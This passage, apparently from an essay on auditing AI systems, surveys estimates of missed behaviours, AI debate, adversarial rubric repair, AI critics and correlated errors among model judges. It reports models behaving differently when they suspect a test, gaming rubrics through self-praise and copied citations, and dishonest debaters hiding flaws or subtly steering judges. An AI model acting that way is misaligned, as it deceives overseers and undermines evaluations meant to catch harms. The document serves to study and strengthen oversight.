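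AuditBench produced another example. After the first round of experiments, the researchers had a model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planned. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. It did this because some training examples mistakenly ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran the experiments again.

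So a search with no set target can find a fault that its designers never thought of. It helped that this fault was very common and easy to recognise once someone looked. The scan also flagged oddities that the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts. These oddities may have been flukes or real but very rare behaviours. When the researchers compared three of the corrected models with the original Llama, they found further problems, such as made-up facts and digressions.

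### Estimating the chance of something new

Auditors who can't find everything can still try to estimate how much they missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species in a forest, and two of their methods don't require describing the species nobody has seen.

I. J. Good published one of these methods in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 transcripts at random and sort what they see into kinds of behaviour. Twelve kinds turn up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is:

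chance that the next transcript shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of transcripts. To see why this works, suppose each of the 12 kinds seen once appeared in a different transcript. A transcript picked at random from the 1,000 then has a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a kind that the other 999 don't. The chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is about the same, because it is compared with 1,000 transcripts instead of 999.

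In a million further conversations of the same sort, about 12,000 would then show something the audit hadn't seen. Those conversations might all show the same behaviour or thousands of different ones, and the estimate can't distinguish these cases. It is also fairly rough, because with so few observations, chance alone could easily have produced a figure from about 0.5% to 2%.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied the same reasoning to fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to expose faults. Each input counts as a sample, and each new behaviour of the program counts as a species. Testers can then estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new, which helps them decide when to stop.

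The method assumes that the next transcript comes from the same source as the sample, but test conversations often don't resemble real use. Schwettmann points out that agents trained to find failures learn which situations cause them, but not how often those situations arise, so researchers have to estimate how often they arise separately, from user data or realistic simulations. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without saying so. Even a very large sample of tests may then be a poor guide to what happens after release.

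The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. One mention of a goblin and one of a gremlin add two to f₁ if they are separate kinds, but nothing if both are "creatures", because that kind has then been seen twice. If half of the 12 were errors by the model that labelled the transcripts, the estimate should have been 0.6%. A behaviour that the model doesn't recognise as unusual is never counted, however many transcripts contain it.

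### Estimating how many problems remain

The other method, *capture–recapture*, estimates a number of problems instead of a probability. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For an audit, two auditors examine the same model separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists:

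N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The second auditor found 15 problems, including 10 of the 20 that the first auditor found. If the second auditor found the same share of all the problems, the total is 30. Together the two auditors found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves about five that neither has found.

The result depends heavily on the overlap. Suppose there are 30 problems, but both auditors tend to notice the same ones, so 14 appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 300 / 14, or about 21. The auditors have found 21 different problems between them, so almost none seem to remain, when there are actually nine. Shared blind spots cause the auditors to miss more problems while lowering the estimate of how many they missed. This is a particular concern when both auditors are AI models, since different models often make the same errors.

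Even two independent auditors can underestimate the total number of problems if some are harder to find than others. Suppose each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy problems and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each auditor finds 20 problems, and about 16.4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 24, and the auditors have together found nearly that many. The true total is 40, so about 16 are still unseen, almost all of them hard.

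The method therefore assumes that:

- finding a problem doesn't make one auditor any more or less likely to find it if the other has
- the problems are about equally easy to find
- the auditors can tell when two reports describe the same problem
- the reports are genuine, and the model doesn't change between audits

Violations can also make the estimate too high. If one auditor specialises in conversations and another in internal activity, they may have few findings in common even when they have found nearly everything. Overestimating is usually the safer error. Using different methods also finds more problems, just as Petri's summaries and ordinary chat each revealed behaviours that the other tended to miss.

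In *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992), Eick and colleagues applied capture–recapture to reviews of software designs, treating each reviewer's findings like a separate catch of fish. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed an older variant in the 1970s, in which known bugs are planted in a program. If testers find 7 of 10 planted bugs and 14 genuine ones, they have presumably found about 70% of the genuine bugs too, which implies about 20 genuine bugs in total.

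Auditing games allow the same calculation. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, which would suggest that it finds 70% of natural ones if both kinds were equally easy to find. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because somebody had to think of every planted behaviour.

### Why rare, severe effects escape both estimates

A behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million has a 99.9% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. It also adds almost nothing to the chance that the next transcript will show something new, so a Good–Turing estimate of 1.2% for that chance could be accurate whether or not the behaviour exists. Yet a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would show the behaviour about 100 times a day, and if the behaviour is handing over a dangerous design, a single instance may be enough to cause serious harm.

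To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, auditors relying on random sampling alone would need to check about three million transcripts and find no sign of it. They would also need to know what signs to look for.

Capture–recapture fails because neither auditor is likely to find the behaviour. If both miss it, the true total rises by one but the estimate stays the same, because the estimate depends only on the two auditors' lists and their overlap. Even if the estimated total were accurate, the behaviour would count as one problem among 30, with the same weight as an irritating turn of phrase.

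These estimates are therefore better grounds for continuing an audit than for ending one. If one in twenty transcripts still reveals something new, the auditors haven't finished, but a rate near zero doesn't show that nothing terrible remains. Auditors are more likely to find the worst behaviour if they seek out dangerous situations, but the transcripts are then no longer a random sample of ordinary use, which makes it harder to estimate how often anything new would appear after release.

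## Using adversaries to generate new checks

Auditors are more likely to find a dangerous behaviour if someone suggests where to look, and an opponent rewarded for finding faults has a reason to suggest places. William_S's critic worked this way, but its reward also encouraged it to talk people out of good plans. Debate adds a second AI with an equally strong reason to answer the criticism.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic rules:

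1. Two AI agents see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

In their example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the faster service, but can easily see why both matter.

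Wentworth's inventor could use debate in the same way. If Alice advises him to publish his design, Bob can win by pointing out the bomb, even though the inventor never thought of it. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods in which people break a hard question into smaller ones themselves. Debate can work even if finding the right smaller questions is "superhumanly difficult".

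The inventor no longer has to rely on a single AI's answer, but he still has to choose a broad enough topic for the debate. The bomb is decisive in a debate about whether to publish the design, but irrelevant to one about whether the generator will produce cheap power.

Let H(x, y) = 1 if the judge would still approve plan x after hearing objection y. In the simplest debate, Alice proposes a plan and Bob makes one objection. If both play perfectly, Alice looks for a plan x such that:

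H(x, y) = 1 for every possible objection y

The judge hears only one objection, but if Bob always chooses the most damaging one, a plan that survives it would survive the others too. In longer debates, Alice can reply. Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can only make quick checks could in theory settle a very large class of problems through such debates, including who wins many complex board games. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

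In practice, debate depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper describes a simple test with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. So opponents can help a judge who sees very little. But the programs couldn't lie about the pixels, and the judge was already trained to recognize all ten digits, advantages that someone judging a fusion generator doesn't have.

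### Flaws that nobody can locate

The judge in a debate has to recognise a flaw once someone points it out. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may cling to what they already believe, or may be unable to follow the ideas a good argument depends on. Debaters can sometimes narrow a dispute to one simple step, even in a proof thousands of pages long, but informal reasoning may not divide into such simple steps.

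Sometimes the opponent can't point out the flaw either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human judges and debaters, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The debater picks a plausible claim that would support the wrong answer but has only about a 50% chance of being true, then defends it with another such claim, and so on. Some of these claims will probably be false, but neither debater knows which.

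They give a simplified example about a very large number. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number has prime factors, but the test doesn't identify them. The dishonest debater replies that there are no prime factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can also insist that the proof behind the test contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it.

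If a vague objection is enough for the judge to reject a plan, a dishonest critic can block any complicated plan. But some vague objections are honest warnings, and a judge who never rejects a plan because of one will ignore those warnings.

Checking steps at random helps only if errors are common. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 50. If 100 steps are wrong, the judge will almost certainly find one, but if only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 5%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

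*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how an honest opponent can win without locating the flaw in an argument. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, her opponent, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the errors in her argument, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any one estimate is wrong.

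Bob can defeat some true arguments in the same way, so an honest Alice needs an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim, which is usually the safer mistake when the claim is that a plan is safe. (In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a revised version, because the original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem.)

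Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of 60 published papers support it, and Alice says that 40 do. If the claim is false, no more than 30 papers really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 10 of her 40. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random:

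chance of catching a false subclaim ≥ (40 − 30) / 40 = 1/4

If Alice had said that 31 papers supported the claim, a single mistake could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 31. Instead, he would object that her argument was too sensitive to one error.

The debaters can break each subclaim down again. After d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is and equals 4 in this example. With three levels, his chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. A person would judge one simple subclaim in each debate. To check everything, people would have to judge 216,000 (60³) subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not just on average.

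They assume a rule about which subclaims settle the question, and that people can easily verify this rule. That is reasonable when everyone has agreed to count papers. But suppose Alice argues that the generator is safe to publish because it won't explode, leak radiation or overheat. All three subclaims may be true and easy to check, and an inventor who has never thought of bombs might well agree that they settle the question. Bob could object in an ordinary debate, but the theorem doesn't show that people will notice what a rule leaves out.

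A judge can also reach the right verdict without learning everything that matters. Bob needs only one serious enough flaw to win. If he wins by showing that the generator breaks planning rules, the bomb may never come up. If the inventor then fixed the planning problem, the generator would need another debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that a debater can often choose between several winning arguments, and may use that freedom to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their model, a debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to lose the debate, but the information these shifts convey adds up over many rounds. They propose checking for shifts that persist from round to round, which makes this kind of influence harder but gives the verifier more work.

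### Attacking the rubric

A debate examines one plan at a time. An opponent can also attack a rubric, so that evaluators can use the improved version on every later response. This is the idea behind RubricArmor, which Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rubric for a question.
2. An attacker writes a complete response that is meant to pass every criterion but fail the task badly, and explains what is wrong with it.
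3. A verifier marks the response against the rubric. If it fails a criterion, the attacker can use the marks to revise it.
4. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, decides whether the alleged defect is really there and whether it does serious harm.
5. If so, a repair agent changes the rubric as little as possible to catch this defect and similar ones. It can add a criterion, sharpen one or correct one.
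6. The verifier marks the same response again. The new rubric must give it a lower score, and a reviewer must agree that the change is justified and doesn't exclude good answers.
7. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

When the response that puts Paris in Asia passes the original rubric, the judge confirms that the error is real and serious. The repair agent then adds a criterion about the continent, and the response fails. In another example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what it must contain, so a wrong definition passes. The repair agent makes the existing criterion more precise.

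Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses in which one response was known to be better. A rubric earned a point when the better response got the higher score and half a point for a tie. They also tested two reduced versions of the method:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the question | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no response | 71.69% |
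| Attacker writes responses without deliberate defects, and no judge confirms any | 72.80% |
| ChasingTail, the best rival method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Asking the critic to describe defects without writing a response is much like asking a model what its rubric has missed. This version gained only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the full method, and on one set it reduced accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that changes based on unconfirmed defects can penalise good responses. Making the critic produce an actual failure that somebody else can examine seems to help a great deal.

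Accuracy improved without the rubrics getting much longer. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. The gain varied with the model that ran the process. With GLM-5.1, which already wrote good rubrics, accuracy on those tests rose by less than a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 real user questions. Models trained with RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. RubricArmor raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model from 15.62% to 24.34%, while ChasingTail raised it to 22.84%. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor raised the win rate from 39.95% to 42.43%, and the next-best method reached 42.15%.

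The trained models also scored better on criteria that doctors had written for difficult health questions, none of which had appeared in training. This is encouraging because Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics could make answers worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. But another AI graded the answers, and Yang and colleagues call the result only indirect evidence that models exploit their rubrics less.

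### Learning from what the model does

Before training begins, RubricArmor tries to predict how a model will exploit a rubric. Other methods use the model's actual responses during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from an earlier version, and turns any important difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. It usually makes eight comparisons per question and produces about eight new criteria. It is instructed to base each criterion on the responses, not on its own knowledge.

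This method can reveal habits that few people would think to forbid in advance. For example, models trained on rubrics sometimes praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grading model often gives them higher marks as a result. The method produced gains of up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics alone.

The paper also gives a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction:

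‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the direction in which the true reward would push the model, and g_R is the direction in which the rubric pushes it. The square root measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If two criteria are missing, with weights of 3 and 2, adding the one with weight 3 to the rubric reduces this total from 5 to 2 and the bound by 60%. The proof assumes that the listed criteria are correct and have the right weights, and it gives no estimate of how much weight is still missing.

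*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) uses a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. For each question, another model reads several reports and the search results behind them, then writes positive criteria for useful features the rubric doesn't yet reward and negative criteria for bad habits. For instance, when reports contained passages copied word for word to make their citations look accurate, a negative criterion could discourage the copying.

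To limit the number of criteria, Shao and colleagues keep those on which the reports' scores vary most, along with an initial set that they never remove. They delete any new criterion on which every report gets the same score. This makes sense in training, because such a criterion doesn't help distinguish better reports from worse ones. But if every report has the same serious fault, they will all fail the criterion that describes it, and the system will delete that criterion, leaving the fault unpenalized even though it had been identified. An evaluator deciding whether to approve the model should keep the criteria that every report fails.

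The finished model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before this stage of training and slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research (64.9). This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics during training.

More recent methods also train the model that writes the rubrics. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), this model competes at every step with the model it grades, writing finer criteria as the answers improve. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.0 points over fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. All these methods learn only from faults that appear in the sampled responses, so they will usually miss very rare faults.

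### Defects that the judge doesn't recognise

RubricArmor can construct a rare failure without waiting for it to happen, but it can repair only defects that its attacker produces and its judge recognises. In the main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played both roles. If it had no information that two drugs were dangerous together, it would be unlikely to combine them deliberately as the attacker or to flag the combination as the judge. The judge also considers only the defect that the attacker describes, so it can miss a major error if the attacker describes a minor one in the same response.

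More rounds don't necessarily solve this. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off, and for more than half the questions the process stopped early because three rounds had produced no accepted change. Yang and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that the rubrics converge. But the process would also stop if the attacker stopped producing new attacks or the judge kept missing real defects. They acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can enter the rubric, and call for stronger ways of confirming defects.

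For some tasks, an outside source can check whether a critic is right. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic searches for an input that will make a program fail, and the system compares the program's output on that input with a reference solution's. For factual writing, the critic flags a statement as likely false, and the system checks it against Wikipedia. These methods don't depend on whether a judge finds the criticism convincing, but they need a correct solution or a reliable reference, which nobody has for a decision like whether to publish a new generator.

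### Why catching old defects proves little

People often respond to a newly discovered defect by adding a check for it. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives an unusually frank account of how little this can prove. The paper describes software for measuring whether AI agents help banks validate their credit models. Three early versions passed all their own checks, while containing nine defects between them:

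| Version | Checks passed | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 |

In one of these defects, a program that was supposed to compare a bank's model with a reference never ran the bank's model, so every comparison passed. Another defect left missing answers out of the calculation, so an agent that gave no answer was not marked wrong. In reviews done with help from AI, the author found the defects that the checks had missed.

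Ahmadi Achachlouei then built 16 faulty versions of the software to reproduce the nine defects. The current checks reject all 16, but three passed until the author added checks aimed specifically at them. The paper therefore describes the perfect score as "regression evidence, not a measure of detection power". The score shows that the checks would catch these old defects if they came back.

The score is much weaker evidence about new defects. Anyone who finds 16 defects and writes a check for each can score 16 out of 16, whether those checks would catch 90% of future defects or only 5%. The paper illustrates this with hints that give away the answer to a test case. The software already checked for wording that might give it away, but when the author added three hints in different words, each passed all 64 checks.

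A new check can catch more than the defect that prompted it. RubricArmor's rubrics got better at judging pairs of responses that weren't used to repair them, so at least some of the changes must have been useful more widely. Testing a new check on defects that nobody used when writing it would show whether it also catches other problems.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used adversaries to generate new checks for a system that evaluates AI agents when information changes partway through a task. In one test, a clinic appointment moves to another location after the agent has looked it up. The system has to decide from the records whether the test ran properly and whether the agent succeeded. Claude agents had built the system, so the researchers asked other AI models to design corrupted records that it should reject.

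In one challenge, GPT-6 had access to the rules and the record format, but not the code, and described 56 cases. The researchers created the corresponding records themselves. After a review, 36 cases went into the final test. The system caught 24 of the 26 corrupted records and gave no verdict on the other two. It accepted all ten valid records.

In another challenge, a Gemini agent designed the cases and also wrote the program that created the records. The researchers ran the program without reading it. The system caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, gave no verdict on two and accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected three of 16 valid records.

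The difference might be partly due to the researchers' role in preparing the GPT-6 cases, or the Gemini agent may have chosen harder ones. Some of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts may also have been wrong, since Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of them. They kept the original results instead of removing those cases after seeing the scores. Even so, anyone who had seen only the GPT-6 results would have had a much more favourable impression of the system.

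Simple checks of the raw logs caught only four of Gemini's 39 corruptions, so the system was useful. But its score of 25 out of 39 comes from a test against one adversary, which started from only one set of records for each of two kinds of task. If the researchers add checks for the 12 corruptions that got through, they can no longer use those cases to estimate how well the system detects new ones. They will need new cases from someone who hasn't seen the added checks, preferably an adversary that doesn't share the blind spots of GPT-6, Gemini or the Claude agents that built the system.

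## Whether AI assistance widens or narrows what people check

Suppose Wentworth's inventor asks an assistant to list everything that could go wrong if he publishes his design, and it gives him twelve dangers. He is clearly better off for having asked if the list includes the bomb, but he may be worse off if it doesn't, because a list that long looks complete and he might otherwise have spent time thinking of dangers himself.

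An AI assistant can raise dangers that would never have occurred to the evaluator. But if it lists twelve, the time the evaluator spends on those isn't available for a thirteenth. The evaluator's own review adds protection only to the extent that the two miss different things. If both overlook the same danger, reading the assistant's list more carefully won't help.

### Finding more faults with help

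In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew about the bugs, they could tell which critiques had caught them.

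McAleese and colleagues then asked contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python to review code. Some started from a blank page, while others started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors from the same pool rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own. Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, meaning their reviews were less likely to leave out a clear and severe problem. Their reviews also included more nitpicks and imaginary bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT produced by itself. Critics that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs and invent more false ones, and the researchers didn't know what balance would be best.

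CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When people reviewed the answers it had criticised, with the criticism in front of them, they agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without any criticism, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's advantage, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and some people may have agreed too readily with a confident criticism. But CriticGPT did direct people's attention to answers that would otherwise have passed.

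The contractors may have added little, since their reviews with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than reviews by CriticGPT alone. If a critic finds 70% of serious bugs and a person independently finds 40%, together they should find 82%. Perhaps CriticGPT had already found nearly everything the contractors could have found. Or perhaps the contractors spent their time judging its comments instead of looking for other bugs, since they often kept or deleted comments but more rarely added any. We can't tell which from the experiment. Somebody had already caught the bugs in this comparison in ordinary work, so the result is weak evidence about faults that people never notice. Today's models would presumably catch far more than CriticGPT did, which makes it more important to know what the human reviewer still adds.

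CriticGPT comments on finished work, while other tools help people decide what to test. With AdaTest, a user gives a few example tests and a language model writes more like them. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) report in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* that AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than the methods available at the time. But users still had to come up with the topics, so most of the help came after they had decided where to look. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) notes that people find it hard to think of new topics even when testing how well a model recognises a single object, such as a stop sign. Its method uses GPT-3 to suggest topics instead, for example by asking it what might make the sign hard to see.

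Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six practitioners use an extended version of AdaTest for half an hour each. Three tested a model that labels text as positive or negative, and three tested a question-answering bot. A language model wrote the tests behind 80% of the failures found in the first task and 64% in the second, but the people supplied much of the variety. They created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. One person started asking the bot about maths after noticing a child's maths textbook in the room, which no assistant could have known about. Later, people also followed up surprising results from the tool's suggestions, such as a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas. The study was small and had no comparison group, and people testing different systems would naturally choose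 different topics.

### Longer lists that look more alike

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) measures more directly whether suggestions widen a search. It studies Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to generate ideas related to a subject the user types in, such as its types, causes and effects. Weaver then displays a varied selection that the user can expand. In the study, 20 graduate students tested whether ChatGPT could identify which side a piece of text takes on feminism or climate change. Each student tested one subject with Weaver and the other without it, and in both cases also had an AI to suggest individual tests.

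With Weaver, the students identified 57.6% more ideas worth testing. To check that these weren't variations on the same few themes, the researchers grouped similar ideas into clusters, and found that the students also covered 47.7% more clusters. Without Weaver, they increasingly returned to themes they had already covered. But they found about 11 failures in each 25-minute session with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect the extra ideas to help people find more failures in longer sessions, when those without the tool run out of things to test. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

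Weaver also changed which ideas people considered. When the subject was feminism, students who used it explored violence much more often than students who didn't, but they rarely explored science and technology, which the other students did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the users may have anchored too heavily on what the tool proposed. So the tool can lengthen a person's list and still lead them to omit something they would otherwise have included.

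Everything Weaver generated for the two subjects included 87% of the ideas about feminism that students had come up with unaided, and 91% of those about climate change. The ideas it missed on these and two other subjects were often very specific or combined two other ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. Weaver had usually generated both parts of a combined idea, but a person had to put them together. The inventor's list could omit the bomb for the same reason, even if it included both "home-built generators" and "nuclear weapons".

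This matters more when many people use the same assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wenger and Kenett that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, readers judged short stories more creative when the writers could get ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

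The same arithmetic could easily apply to looking for dangers, though that is a different task from writing a story. Suppose ten reviewers working alone each raise six concerns, three of which nobody else raises. Together they raise at least 30. With an assistant, each might raise nine, but if all of these come from the same 20 suggestions, the group can raise at most 20. Each reviewer would correctly feel that the assistant had broadened their thinking, but the organisation would check fewer concerns overall.

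### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Radiologists were using software that marks suspicious areas on scans long before language models. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues studied what happens when this software misses something. Twenty professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

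The readers with the software recognised fewer of the cancers on average than those without it. The difference was largest for cancers that the software hadn't marked correctly. The readers with the software could still see the whole scan, but they may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, or taken the absence of a mark as evidence that an area was healthy.

The software failed far more often in this test than it would in a clinic, so the result doesn't show that it did harm overall. The two groups were also made up of different people. But the study separates the effect of the software's help on cases it gets right from the effect on cases it gets wrong, which an average would combine. An evaluator worried about consequences no one thought to ask about should care most about the cases it gets wrong.

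### "Looks Fine to Me"

Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position when the automated checks pass. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, which then went through some basic checks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a mistake that the checks caught, and in two it contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the checks didn't catch.

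The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent about it. One task was to calculate what a customer owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't be zero.

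The researchers recorded usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. Most people did check further before handing in their work, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the problem:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Aimed a check at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
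| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The two remaining fixes came from untargeted checks or from reading the code. Of the 43 defects that went unfixed, 34 were failures of coverage, because nothing the participants did exposed the problem. In five others, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Better questions would have helped with most but not all of these misses.

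Participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't. In 79% of the unfixed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. They may have felt more thorough because they had found something, but the gap suggests that asking people what they checked could be more useful than asking how sure they are.

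The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% in both rounds), but they were much better at recognising the defect, and their checks seemed more relevant. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

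This experiment tested how people oversee an agent doing the work. It didn't test whether a dedicated evaluation assistant helps them, and a critic like CriticGPT might well have pointed out the missing refunds. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent, so it can't show that AI made people check less. It does show that a human reviewer may provide little protection when the available checks pass, even if the reviewer knows the checks are incomplete and makes some of their own.

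Some participants asked the agent to do the checking. One said they mostly copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs where code often fails. That is a reasonable request, but an agent that misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it checks the code. Another participant first asked what the supplied example left out, noticed that it never tested whether the program treated capital and lowercase letters the same, tried it, and found that the program failed.

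### When the reviewers are all models

An organisation might hope to avoid one assistant's blind spots by using several. This works only if the assistants make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Random guessing is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people presumably converge on those too. But models from different companies also made similar mistakes, and more accurate pairs tended to agree on more of their errors.

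Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because good models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A basic version of the measure is:

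similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these two models actually agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to every option. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

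They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that makes the same errors as the model it is grading will tend to mark those errors correct.

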